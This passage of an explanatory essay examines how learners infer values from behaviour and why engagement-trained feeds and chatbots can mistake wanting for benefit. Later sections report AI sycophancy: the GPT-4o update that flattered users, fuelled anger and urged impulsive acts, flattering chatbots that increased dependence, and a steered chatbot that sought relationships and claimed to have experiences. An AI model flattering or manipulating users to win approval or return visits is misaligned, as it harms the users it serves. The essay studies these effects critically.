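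The circle then stood between the two characters on level ground. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These babies looked for about 28 seconds on average when the circle went to the square, and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle. They apparently expected it to choose the triangle, which it had worked harder to reach. Other babies reacted the same way when the circle climbed ramps of different steepness or jumped gaps of different widths, so the babies weren't just responding to height.

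Liu and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for effort, in which the value of an action is its reward minus its cost. Suppose jumping the low barrier has a cost of 1, the medium one 2 and the tall one 3. The circle jumps the low barrier for the square but not the medium one, so the square must be worth between 1 and 2 to it. It jumps the medium barrier for the triangle but not the tall one, so the triangle must be worth between 2 and 3. Without the refusals, the babies would know only that the square was worth at least 1 and the triangle at least 2, and the circle might still prefer the square.

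Danger can reveal value in the same way. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of how one-year-olds interpret risky actions, gives the example of a parent who chases a child along the edge of a cliff. The parent accepts the danger because the child's safety matters more.

The inference works because effort and value normally go together, as they do in a healthy, hungry rat. But the babies only had to predict where the circle would go next, and they could do that even if the circle were acting on a compulsion. Likewise, someone who had watched the man at the slot machine could predict that he would cross town to reach a casino, but would be wrong to assume from this that gambling does him good.

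### One set of choices, several explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning turns this inference into a method for machines. Instead of learning from rewards, the machine observes someone's behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a))

P(a) is the chance that the person chooses option a, U(a) is its value to them, and β is how consistently they choose the more valuable option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the most valuable option.

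Suppose a woman chooses every evening between scrolling through a feed and reading a book, and picks the feed 88% of the time. With β at 1, the learner infers that the feed is worth about 2 more to her than the book, because the gap in value is the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12.

Her choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so if β were 0.5, the gap would be 4. This doesn't matter much, because the feed would still be worth more than the book. But if β were −1, she would be systematically choosing the worse option, and the book would be worth 2 more than the feed. Her choices don't rule this out, though it seems absurd.

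Now suppose that her choices follow liking plus wanting, and that a buzz from her phone is the cue that makes her want the feed. These two explanations fit her evenings equally well:

| Liking for the feed minus liking for the book | Extra pull from the cue | Feed chosen with the cue | Feed chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

More evenings of the same kind won't help the learner choose between them. It can estimate the total to within about 0.6 after 100 evenings and about 0.06 after 10,000, but neither estimate shows how much of the total is liking.

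Based on the last column, the learner could silence the phone on randomly chosen evenings and see how often she picks the feed. If she picks it 27% of the time, the remaining gap is −1, so the cue was adding 3.

That conclusion holds only if the cue changes wanting and nothing else. She might also learn from the buzz that a friend has posted, which would make the feed better on those evenings. If the learner removes the cue by putting the phone in another room, she also has to get up and fetch it. A liking gap of 2, less 3 for the effort of fetching the phone, would produce the same 27%. And if boredom has also become a cue, some of the pull will remain without the buzz. If 1 remains, the liking gap is −2.

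Her choice may also depend on considered desire. She might enjoy the feed more than the book by 1 but think she ought to read, which counts for 2 in the book's favour. Without the cue, the total is again −1. So even a perfect version of the experiment would separate the cue's pull from the other influences on her choice, but not liking from considered desire.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

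The problem is much more general than this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. For the woman, this includes what she would do with and without the buzz. To find out what she values, the learner must split her behaviour into her values and the process that turns them into actions. They call that process a planner, and it contains all her biases and mistakes.

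They prove that any values are compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs arbitrary values with a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour. For example, the woman might care only about gardening but have a planner that makes her scroll most evenings.

A scientist would normally dismiss this explanation and look for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they give three ridiculous explanations that are very short:

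1. The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
2. The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
3. The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks what they hate most.

A few lines of code can build any of these three from a description of the behaviour. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than them. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include details like that.

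Every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which all the values change sign and the planner pursues the reverse of what the person values. The woman with β = −1 is an example.

This could matter a great deal to anyone the learner tries to help. The learner's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for a person and the result it achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a learner does, the person might have values that would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

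There are good reasons to be less pessimistic than this suggests. The claim about simplicity is not fully proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for reasonable languages, and Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that sensible explanations are longer. They also say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Behaviour alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share some assumptions about what others value and how they reason. A learner could start from the same assumptions.

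The claim that the cue changes only wanting is an assumption of this kind, and so is the claim that a rat licking its lips at sugar enjoys it. The rat's reactions are also behaviour, and a sceptic could say that rats lick their lips at tastes they hate. Almost nobody would find this convincing, because we already assume that rats resemble us in this respect. The learner lacks a justified assumption about how people make choices, and observing more choices can't provide one.

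*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (Foxall, 2023) discusses an argument by the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa. If economists infer value only from choices, then it is circular to say that people choose what they value most. Brain measurements might help, because a signal that measured value independently of choices would remove this circularity.

But researchers have to decide which signal represents value. If they pick the one that best matches people's choices, it may track the total of 2 in the woman's case and tell them no more about her liking than her choices did. To separate the parts of that total, they need a signal that they have linked to liking by evidence other than choices, as Berridge's laboratory did with taste reactions.

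### Cue-triggered mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they decide whether a policy makes people better off. They usually rely on revealed preference, which takes people's choices as evidence of what they prefer and treats what they prefer as good for them. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) propose an exception for addiction. They start from the premises that people with addictions often take drugs by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it.

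In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person is usually in a cold mode and weighs all the consequences of taking a drug. A cue can switch them into a hot mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel think this happens because drugs disrupt an automatic system in the brain that forecasts how rewarding something will be.

Suppose the woman picks her feed 27% of the time in cold mode and always in hot mode. To reach 88% overall, the buzz must put her into hot mode on about 84% of evenings. This explains her choices as well as an extra pull of 3 does, but under the two explanations she would respond differently to a new novel that makes reading worth 3 more to her. If the buzz adds a pull of 3, she will now pick the feed only 27% of the time. If it puts her into hot mode, she will still pick it about 84% of the time, because the book doesn't affect her choice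 in that mode.

People with addictions use less when someone rewards them for abstaining, which is evidence against a strict version of the hot mode. The model can partly explain this, because people who know their weakness can respond to a reward by avoiding cues. A better test would offer the reward when the cue is already present.

The model makes it easy to say what is good for a person, because only their cold preferences count, but establishing which choices are mistakes is much harder. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, admit that choices alone can never disprove the claim that people prefer what they choose. Their example is American visitors to London, who often step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know the traffic comes from the right. Read literally, revealed preference implies that they love looking left or enjoy getting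 hurt. This is obviously a mistake, but only because we know they were trying to cross safely.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists who defend revealed preference, reply that it "defines the interest of people to be what they do". In their account of self-control, people care about which options they have as well as which one they choose. Resisting temptation is unpleasant, so someone may prefer not to have the tempting option. The people in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment who set time limits on their phones may have done so to avoid that unpleasantness. On this view, scrolling for longer would not have been a mistake.

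This account can fit a great deal of behaviour, but it does so by assuming that people care about additional things whenever a choice looks odd. Bernheim and Rangel note that it may need strange assumptions about preferences. They propose a stricter way for researchers to identify mistakes, by finding a process that feeds into decisions, such as memory, attention or forecasting, and showing that it malfunctions in circumstances they can specify.

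They set a high standard partly for political reasons. A government that can overrule people's choices in their "true" interests might condemn their religion, their reading or their sexual orientation. They point out that doctors classed homosexuality as a disorder until relatively recently.

Even when a cue clearly changed someone's choice, the choice may not have been a mistake. The economist Daniele Pennesi describes a picture of a starving child that prompts people to donate by bringing out a more altruistic side of them. The picture affects a donor much as the buzz affects the woman, but few people would call the donation a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, also accept that drug use is sometimes rational.

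Siding with a person's earlier preferences is not always right either. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper about how people choose what to learn before a decision, says that the earlier preferences seem the right standard when someone gives in to temptation, and the later ones when illness or parenthood has changed what the person wants. To apply this rule, a learner must already know whether temptation caused the change.

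Bernheim and Rangel offer one argument for the cold preferences that doesn't assume the hot ones are mistaken. If hot states are very brief, weighting each set of preferences by how long it lasts favours the cold ones. This works well for a former smoker who is tempted for only a few minutes a week. It works less well for someone whose phone buzzes all day, because the hot state could take up a large share of their waking life.

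Bernheim and Rangel's later proposal, in *Beyond revealed preference*, avoids overruling any choice. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. The woman sometimes chooses the feed and sometimes the book, so this rule doesn't rank them. That protects her from an overconfident learner, but gives no guidance where it matters most.

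### Learners that allow for bias

Another approach is to tell the learner which mistakes to expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for impatience. In their model, a reward is worth less the longer the wait for it. In the simplest case, its value is divided by 1 + d when it is d days away. A person like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since the two are worth about $3.40 and $3.20 now. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

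In one example, a person makes three trips through a neighbourhood to find lunch, eating at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard learner concludes that they prefer doughnuts. On the trip to the café, however, they take a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop, a detour they wouldn't need unless they expected to be tempted. The extra effort shows how much they want to avoid temptation. When the learner allows for this, it puts the chance that the person prefers the café at 59%.

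Fifty volunteers saw the same three trips, and 54% of them also thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was ±7 percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the person preferred the café gave their highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Volunteers who knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open.

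Evans and colleagues show that a learner can do better than assuming that people value most whatever they choose most often. But they chose in advance which biases the learner could consider, and impatience is not the same as wanting. The feed is equally close whether or not the phone buzzes, so a learner that allows only for impatience can't explain why the buzz changes the woman's choice. Someone could add a cue's pull to the method, but the learner would still depend on their description of how cues work.

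Checking how well the learner predicts behaviour won't always reveal that its model leaves out a bias. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner could predict his smoking almost perfectly without discovering what he values.

Measures of wanting may even predict behaviour better than measures of liking. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviews a test that estimates people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. The test's scores predict behaviour poorly, with average correlations of 0.27 in one analysis of past studies and 0.14 in another. One possible reason is that the test measures liking, while behaviour more often follows wanting. The review gives three other possible reasons, including flaws in the test itself, so this evidence is only suggestive.

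### Which of them matters for welfare

Suppose a learner somehow got everything right about the woman. She likes the feed more than the book by 1, her considered desire favours the book by 2, and the buzz adds a pull of 3 towards the feed. The learner would still have to decide which of these numbers determines what is good for her. Philosophers disagree about this:

| View of what is good for her | What counts | Verdict |
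|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Liking: +1 | Feed |
| Desire theory, counting every desire | Pull and considered desire: 3 − 2 = +1 | Feed |
| Desire theory, counting only considered desire | −2 | Book |
| Endorsement | Whether she approves, on reflection, of spending her evenings this way | Her choices don't settle it |

Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. This explains why the man at the slot machine gains little from his evenings. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about actually doing things as well as enjoying them. A hedonist can reply that these people are afraid of the unfamiliar, or that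 people sometimes care about things that aren't good for them.

Desire theorists think that people's lives go well when they get what they want. If wanting in the sense of an urge counts, as well as considered desire, the theory has trouble with Marian Fischman's cocaine users. It is hard to see how the dose they called worthless did them any good, even though it satisfied their urge. A desire theorist can say that an urge like this isn't a desire of the relevant kind. That seems right, but it limits the theory to considered desires.

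Considered desires can go wrong too. Someone may train for years to become a lawyer because their parents expect it, and hate the work. Their lack of enjoyment is good evidence that something has gone wrong, even though they sincerely chose the career.

Views based on endorsement try to correct for this by asking what people approve of once they know what it is like. But people's judgments about themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change what people say about their own values. In other experiments, people sometimes changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that asks for endorsement therefore has to be careful not to prompt the answer it is looking for.

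Economists who study flawed decisions have a similar disagreement. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2009) describes some proposals that treat well-being as achieving one's objectives and others that assume researchers can measure it directly. Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties with both and presents his work with Rangel as an alternative.

For most everyday choices, the disagreement has no practical effect. A person who enjoys a meal, decided to have it and is glad of it afterwards has benefited on all of these views. The views differ when liking is low and effort is high. Those are also the cases where a learner is most likely to suspect that wanting is driving the pursuit.

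### Pursuit without pleasure

Someone who pursues something without much enjoying it isn't necessarily making a mistake. A parent who gets up at three in the morning to comfort a sick baby may not enjoy a minute of it. A climber may spend days on a cold rock face, exhausted and frightened, and a researcher may spend years on experiments that mostly fail. They get little pleasure at the time, but most of us would say their effort shows what they value.

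A hedonist can accept some of these cases by counting later pleasure. The climber may enjoy the summit and the memory of it for decades, and the parent may enjoy the child's company on other days. So a learner that measured liking only during the activity would underestimate the activity's value even on the hedonist's view. But some people work for results they don't expect to live to see, and a hedonist has to say that any benefit to them comes from the work itself or from looking forward to the result.

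Pleasure at the time can also be a poor guide for simpler reasons, as with the dull but nourishing food in Dayan's model.

Deliberation doesn't always distinguish these cases from compulsion either. The parent who runs along the cliff after a child doesn't stop to weigh the consequences. Seeing the child in danger triggers an overwhelming urge, much as a cue does in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, and the parent doesn't enjoy it. But the parent would have made the same choice after any amount of calm thought.

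The man at the slot machine may put in as much effort as the climber and enjoy it as little. But the climber decided to climb and would defend that decision, while the gambler's urge came from his medication and he might be relieved to lose it. If he sincerely wanted to spend his evenings gambling, and still wanted to after his doctor lowered the dose, it would be much harder to call his gambling a mistake. A learner could not tell from his hours at the machine or his lack of enjoyment whether he sincerely wanted to gamble or would be relieved to lose the urge.

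## What happens when a machine is trained on engagement

A system that only observes the man at the slot machine can mistake his wanting for benefit without harming him. A ranked feed or a chatbot also determines what its users see next, and their responses shape later versions of it. If it makes the same mistake, it gives people more of whatever they want, and their continued pursuit seems to confirm that they are benefiting.

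### The loop

An engagement-ranked feed shows a person some posts, records which ones they click, watch or reply to, and updates its predictions of what will hold their attention. It then shows more posts like the ones they engaged with. Stanford (2026) describes a study of this process on X, whose algorithm measures how long people read, which accounts they follow, what they repost and especially what they reply to. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, says that platforms in effect equate engagement with values because engagement is easy to measure.

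People often reply to posts that annoy them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) sums up a study by saying that the algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it. It adds that people who called themselves Democrats got more of this material, for unclear reasons.

This can happen even if engagement is usually a good guide to benefit. Suppose an app has 100 videos. For 95 of them, engagement equals benefit, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other five have a strong pull, and score 12 for engagement but only 2 for benefit. Overall, engagement and benefit have a high correlation of about 0.75. But if the app shows the five most engaging videos, it will show those five, with a benefit of 2 each, when videos picked at random would average nearly 5.

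Training on engagement may also change the user, much as unpredictable food made rats lastingly more attracted to cues for the food. If developers train a system on return visits over several weeks, it will learn to do whatever makes people keener to return, including changing the people themselves.

*Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built to estimate wanting from engagement. A team that included staff of the games company Square Enix trained it on the records of more than three million players. It predicted how long and how intensely people would go on playing, and the researchers interpreted its internal state as an estimate of each game's incentive salience for the player. They left liking aside because it is difficult to measure outside a laboratory.

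*From Theory to Behaviour* (Bonometti, Ringer and colleagues, 2020) treats engagement and incentive salience as interchangeable. Its neural network infers how rewarding a session was from how much the person played, so it can't distinguish a player who is having fun from one who can't stop. This does no harm if the network is only used to forecast play, but it becomes dangerous if a company redesigns its games to raise the forecast.

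### An impulsive and a deliberate chooser

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a system trained on engagement can fail people even if the company behind it only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

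In their model, each user has an impulsive chooser and a deliberate one. The user views posts one at a time. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive chooser, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate chooser decides whether to stay.

The deliberate chooser gets an average value v from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The formulas for an average visit are

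posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user is glad to see. The second covers the posts they scroll through after they have had enough, each of which brings no value and lowers the total benefit by W. The deliberate chooser foresees this and doesn't open the app if the total benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its content more and more moreish.

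| p | Posts seen per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement peaks at 15 posts, when p is about 0.91 and the benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement always peaks at zero benefit when only p changes. The company would see visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

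Longer visits can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, the user sees 10 posts and gains 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to about 0.83, the user also sees 10 posts but gains only 5. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell these cases apart.

Engagement can mislead even when p is 0, meaning the impulsive chooser plays no part. If posts have a v of 1.5 and a q of 0.9, the user stays for 10 posts and gets a benefit of 5, whereas the original posts gave a benefit of 10 in half the time. The same thing happens when a long series of instructional videos could have been one short video.

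However, moreish content isn't always worse. If each post's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, the benefit grows until p is about 0.55 and then falls.

The impulsive chooser resembles wanting, and also the hot mode in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction. But the engagement model doesn't include pleasure, so a moreish post could be one that the user enjoys and later regrets. The model also assumes that only the deliberate chooser's values count. And p stays the same however often the user comes back, so the model can describe a system that finds people's weaknesses but not one that creates them.

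### What Twitter's ranking selected

Nobody can read p or q from a real feed, but researchers can compare what a ranking selects with what people say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). Twitter's ranking predicted actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

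Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, because some people choose to follow angry accounts. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

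| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see more like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore increased pursuit but barely improved how well the tweets matched what people said they wanted. For political tweets, the match got worse by 0.18 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 43rd.

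The question about seeing more tweets measures considered desire, not liking. The evidence about liking is mixed, because readers of the ranked tweets felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The audit therefore shows a gap between engagement and considered desire, but not that people wanted tweets they disliked.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already picked half of them, so a larger pool might give a better result.

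The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time. Over time, the ranking influences which accounts people follow, so it may have partly shaped even the newest-first tweets.

A more recent and longer experiment, reported by Northwestern (2026), compared engagement ranking with a newest-first feed and with a ranking that demoted extremely frequent posters and toxic posts. Researchers surveyed participants every week for two months. The ranking that demoted those posts reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that people can enjoy a platform without much of what engagement ranking promotes.

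### A month with a friendly chatbot

The most direct attempt to find wanting without liking in people's use of AI is a pair of trials with 3,534 British adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the results. The researchers fixed the chatbot's manner in advance, so the trials test how people respond to a friendly chatbot, not the whole loop in which the chatbot also adapts to their engagement.

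A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers trained a pattern of numbers that, when added to the lists inside Meta's Llama 3.1, made its replies more relationship-seeking. The chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They made five versions by setting the pattern's strength to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't easily change the chatbot's manner by talking to it.

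In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether the topics were personal or political. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial.

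| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

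The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. So people tired of the warm chatbot only a little, and the rest of the change came from getting used to the cold one.

Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Versions with a warmth strength of 0.5 produced the most attachment, and stronger warmth put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical chatbot released in 2025 was at about 0.3, not far below that peak.

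A warm chatbot improved people's mood more just after a conversation, but this benefit faded too. People who discussed personal topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Novelty fades and attachment grows in good friendships too, so the same pattern with a chatbot needn't be a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a good friendship feel better understood over time. People felt less understood by the chatbot over time, with a faster decline for the warmer versions, and the chatbot's warmth didn't improve anyone's health.

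### Whether this is wanting

Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a separation between liking and wanting. Their main measure of wanting was how much people agreed that they felt sad when the week's conversations were over. But sadness at an ending isn't the same as wanting in the neuroscientific sense, which is the pull of a cue and can occur without any feeling. People are often sad when a holiday ends, mostly because they enjoyed it.

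The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to a considered desire or a forecast. People's reports of how much they want something can also fail to reflect changes in their motivation, as happened in Korb and colleagues' experiment with chocolate milk.

The researchers couldn't use attendance to measure pursuit because they paid people to attend. Their one test of behaviour came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down, and 44% did. People who had talked to warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who had talked to cold ones. Participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which fits growing attachment, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

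The trial did not measure dopamine, test whether a cue made people seek out the chatbot, or make them work for a conversation. Its measure of liking is also imperfect, since people may rate a chatbot as "engaging" partly because they feel drawn to it. The trial is good evidence that attachment can grow as appeal fades and that neither guarantees benefit, but it is weak evidence for wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense.

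The researchers also sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell. In 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The sorting ignored the size of each change, so a tiny rise in sadness counted as much as a large one.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare two replies, then making the chatbot more likely to produce the kind they prefer. These judgements record approval in the moment, which is closer to liking than a click or a return visit is. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbot had its largest advantage in the first session, so ratings collected then would overstate how appealing people found it later.

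On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

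The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that the company launched it because trials with users had gone well.

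Those trials recorded usage as well as approval. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's report on the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when tests showed that users kept coming back.

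Approval and return visits are different kinds of evidence. A thumbs-up may mean that the user enjoyed the answer or thought it useful. A user may return out of wanting, out of habit, or because the chatbot helped last time. Time spent is even harder to interpret, because a chatbot that needs ten messages to solve a problem takes more of the user's time than one that needs two. In GPT-4o's case, approval and return visits both favoured the update, so OpenAI could not have used one to detect a problem with the other.

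Flattery can also raise approval while doing harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. The flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

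Unlike the man at the slot machine, these people apparently liked what they got. So a learner could measure liking perfectly and still harm people. Warmth may make the problem worse. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at its coldest test setting and 89% at its warmest.

The main evidence on heavy chatbot use is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with nearly 1,000 people. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different conversation topics, but did not assign how much they used ChatGPT, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

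OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought that fully solving the problem would need larger changes in how companies train their models.

### When engagement does track benefit

People mostly go back to songs, cafés and websites because they got something out of them. Engagement also produces far more data than satisfaction surveys do, and a system that ignored it would often serve people worse.

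Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as they could get. Suppose that p is never above 0.05, every post is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best possible visit lasts five posts and brings a benefit of about 10. Maximising engagement would then reduce that benefit by at most about 1.2.

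The Twitter audit and the chatbot trial both give the defence some support. In the audit, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, across all tweets. In the trial, the largest group of participants, 45%, came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder at parting, about twice the share who came to feel sadder but like it less.

But the preference for ranked tweets was only 0.06 standard deviations, and people who grow fonder of a chatbot haven't necessarily benefited from it. Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee also depends on all the content a system could choose from. A few very moreish posts among thousands would hardly affect the average, but a system optimized for engagement would find them. The guarantee is therefore most useful for something like a library catalogue, where the items are limited and few are moreish, and least useful for a chatbot, because training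 can produce new kinds of answer that nobody has checked.

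## How a learner can tell wanting from liking

A company that ranks videos by engagement could also ask viewers whether they enjoyed the videos, let them choose what to watch in advance, track whether they come back, or take the app away for a while. Some of these methods measure something closer to liking and others something closer to considered desire, and all of them can mislead.

### Ratings and regrets

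The simplest signal is a rating given just after use. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests, from 1 to 5. Few people see the survey, so Meta trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matches were correct, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, using the predictions in ranking produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more total engagement. These are the company's own figures, and a video can match someone's interests without giving them much pleasure.

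The answers also depend on the wording. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants had found that people answer quite differently when asked about their own anger at a post than when asked about other people's, and that they rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. One platform said its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers, so a prediction for one person and one video isn't very reliable.

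Another study from Meta shows what can go wrong when a company chooses which question to ask its users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers in 18 countries one of three questions about a video, then tested whether the answer helped predict if the viewer would return the next day.

| Answer added to the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
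| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The researchers recommend the last question, which predicts pursuit best because it asks people to forecast their own pursuit. A smoker could truthfully answer "very likely" about cigarettes without enjoying them. The question about whether the video was worth watching comes closer to measuring liking, but it added nothing to the prediction. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts whether people return may end up measuring wanting again.

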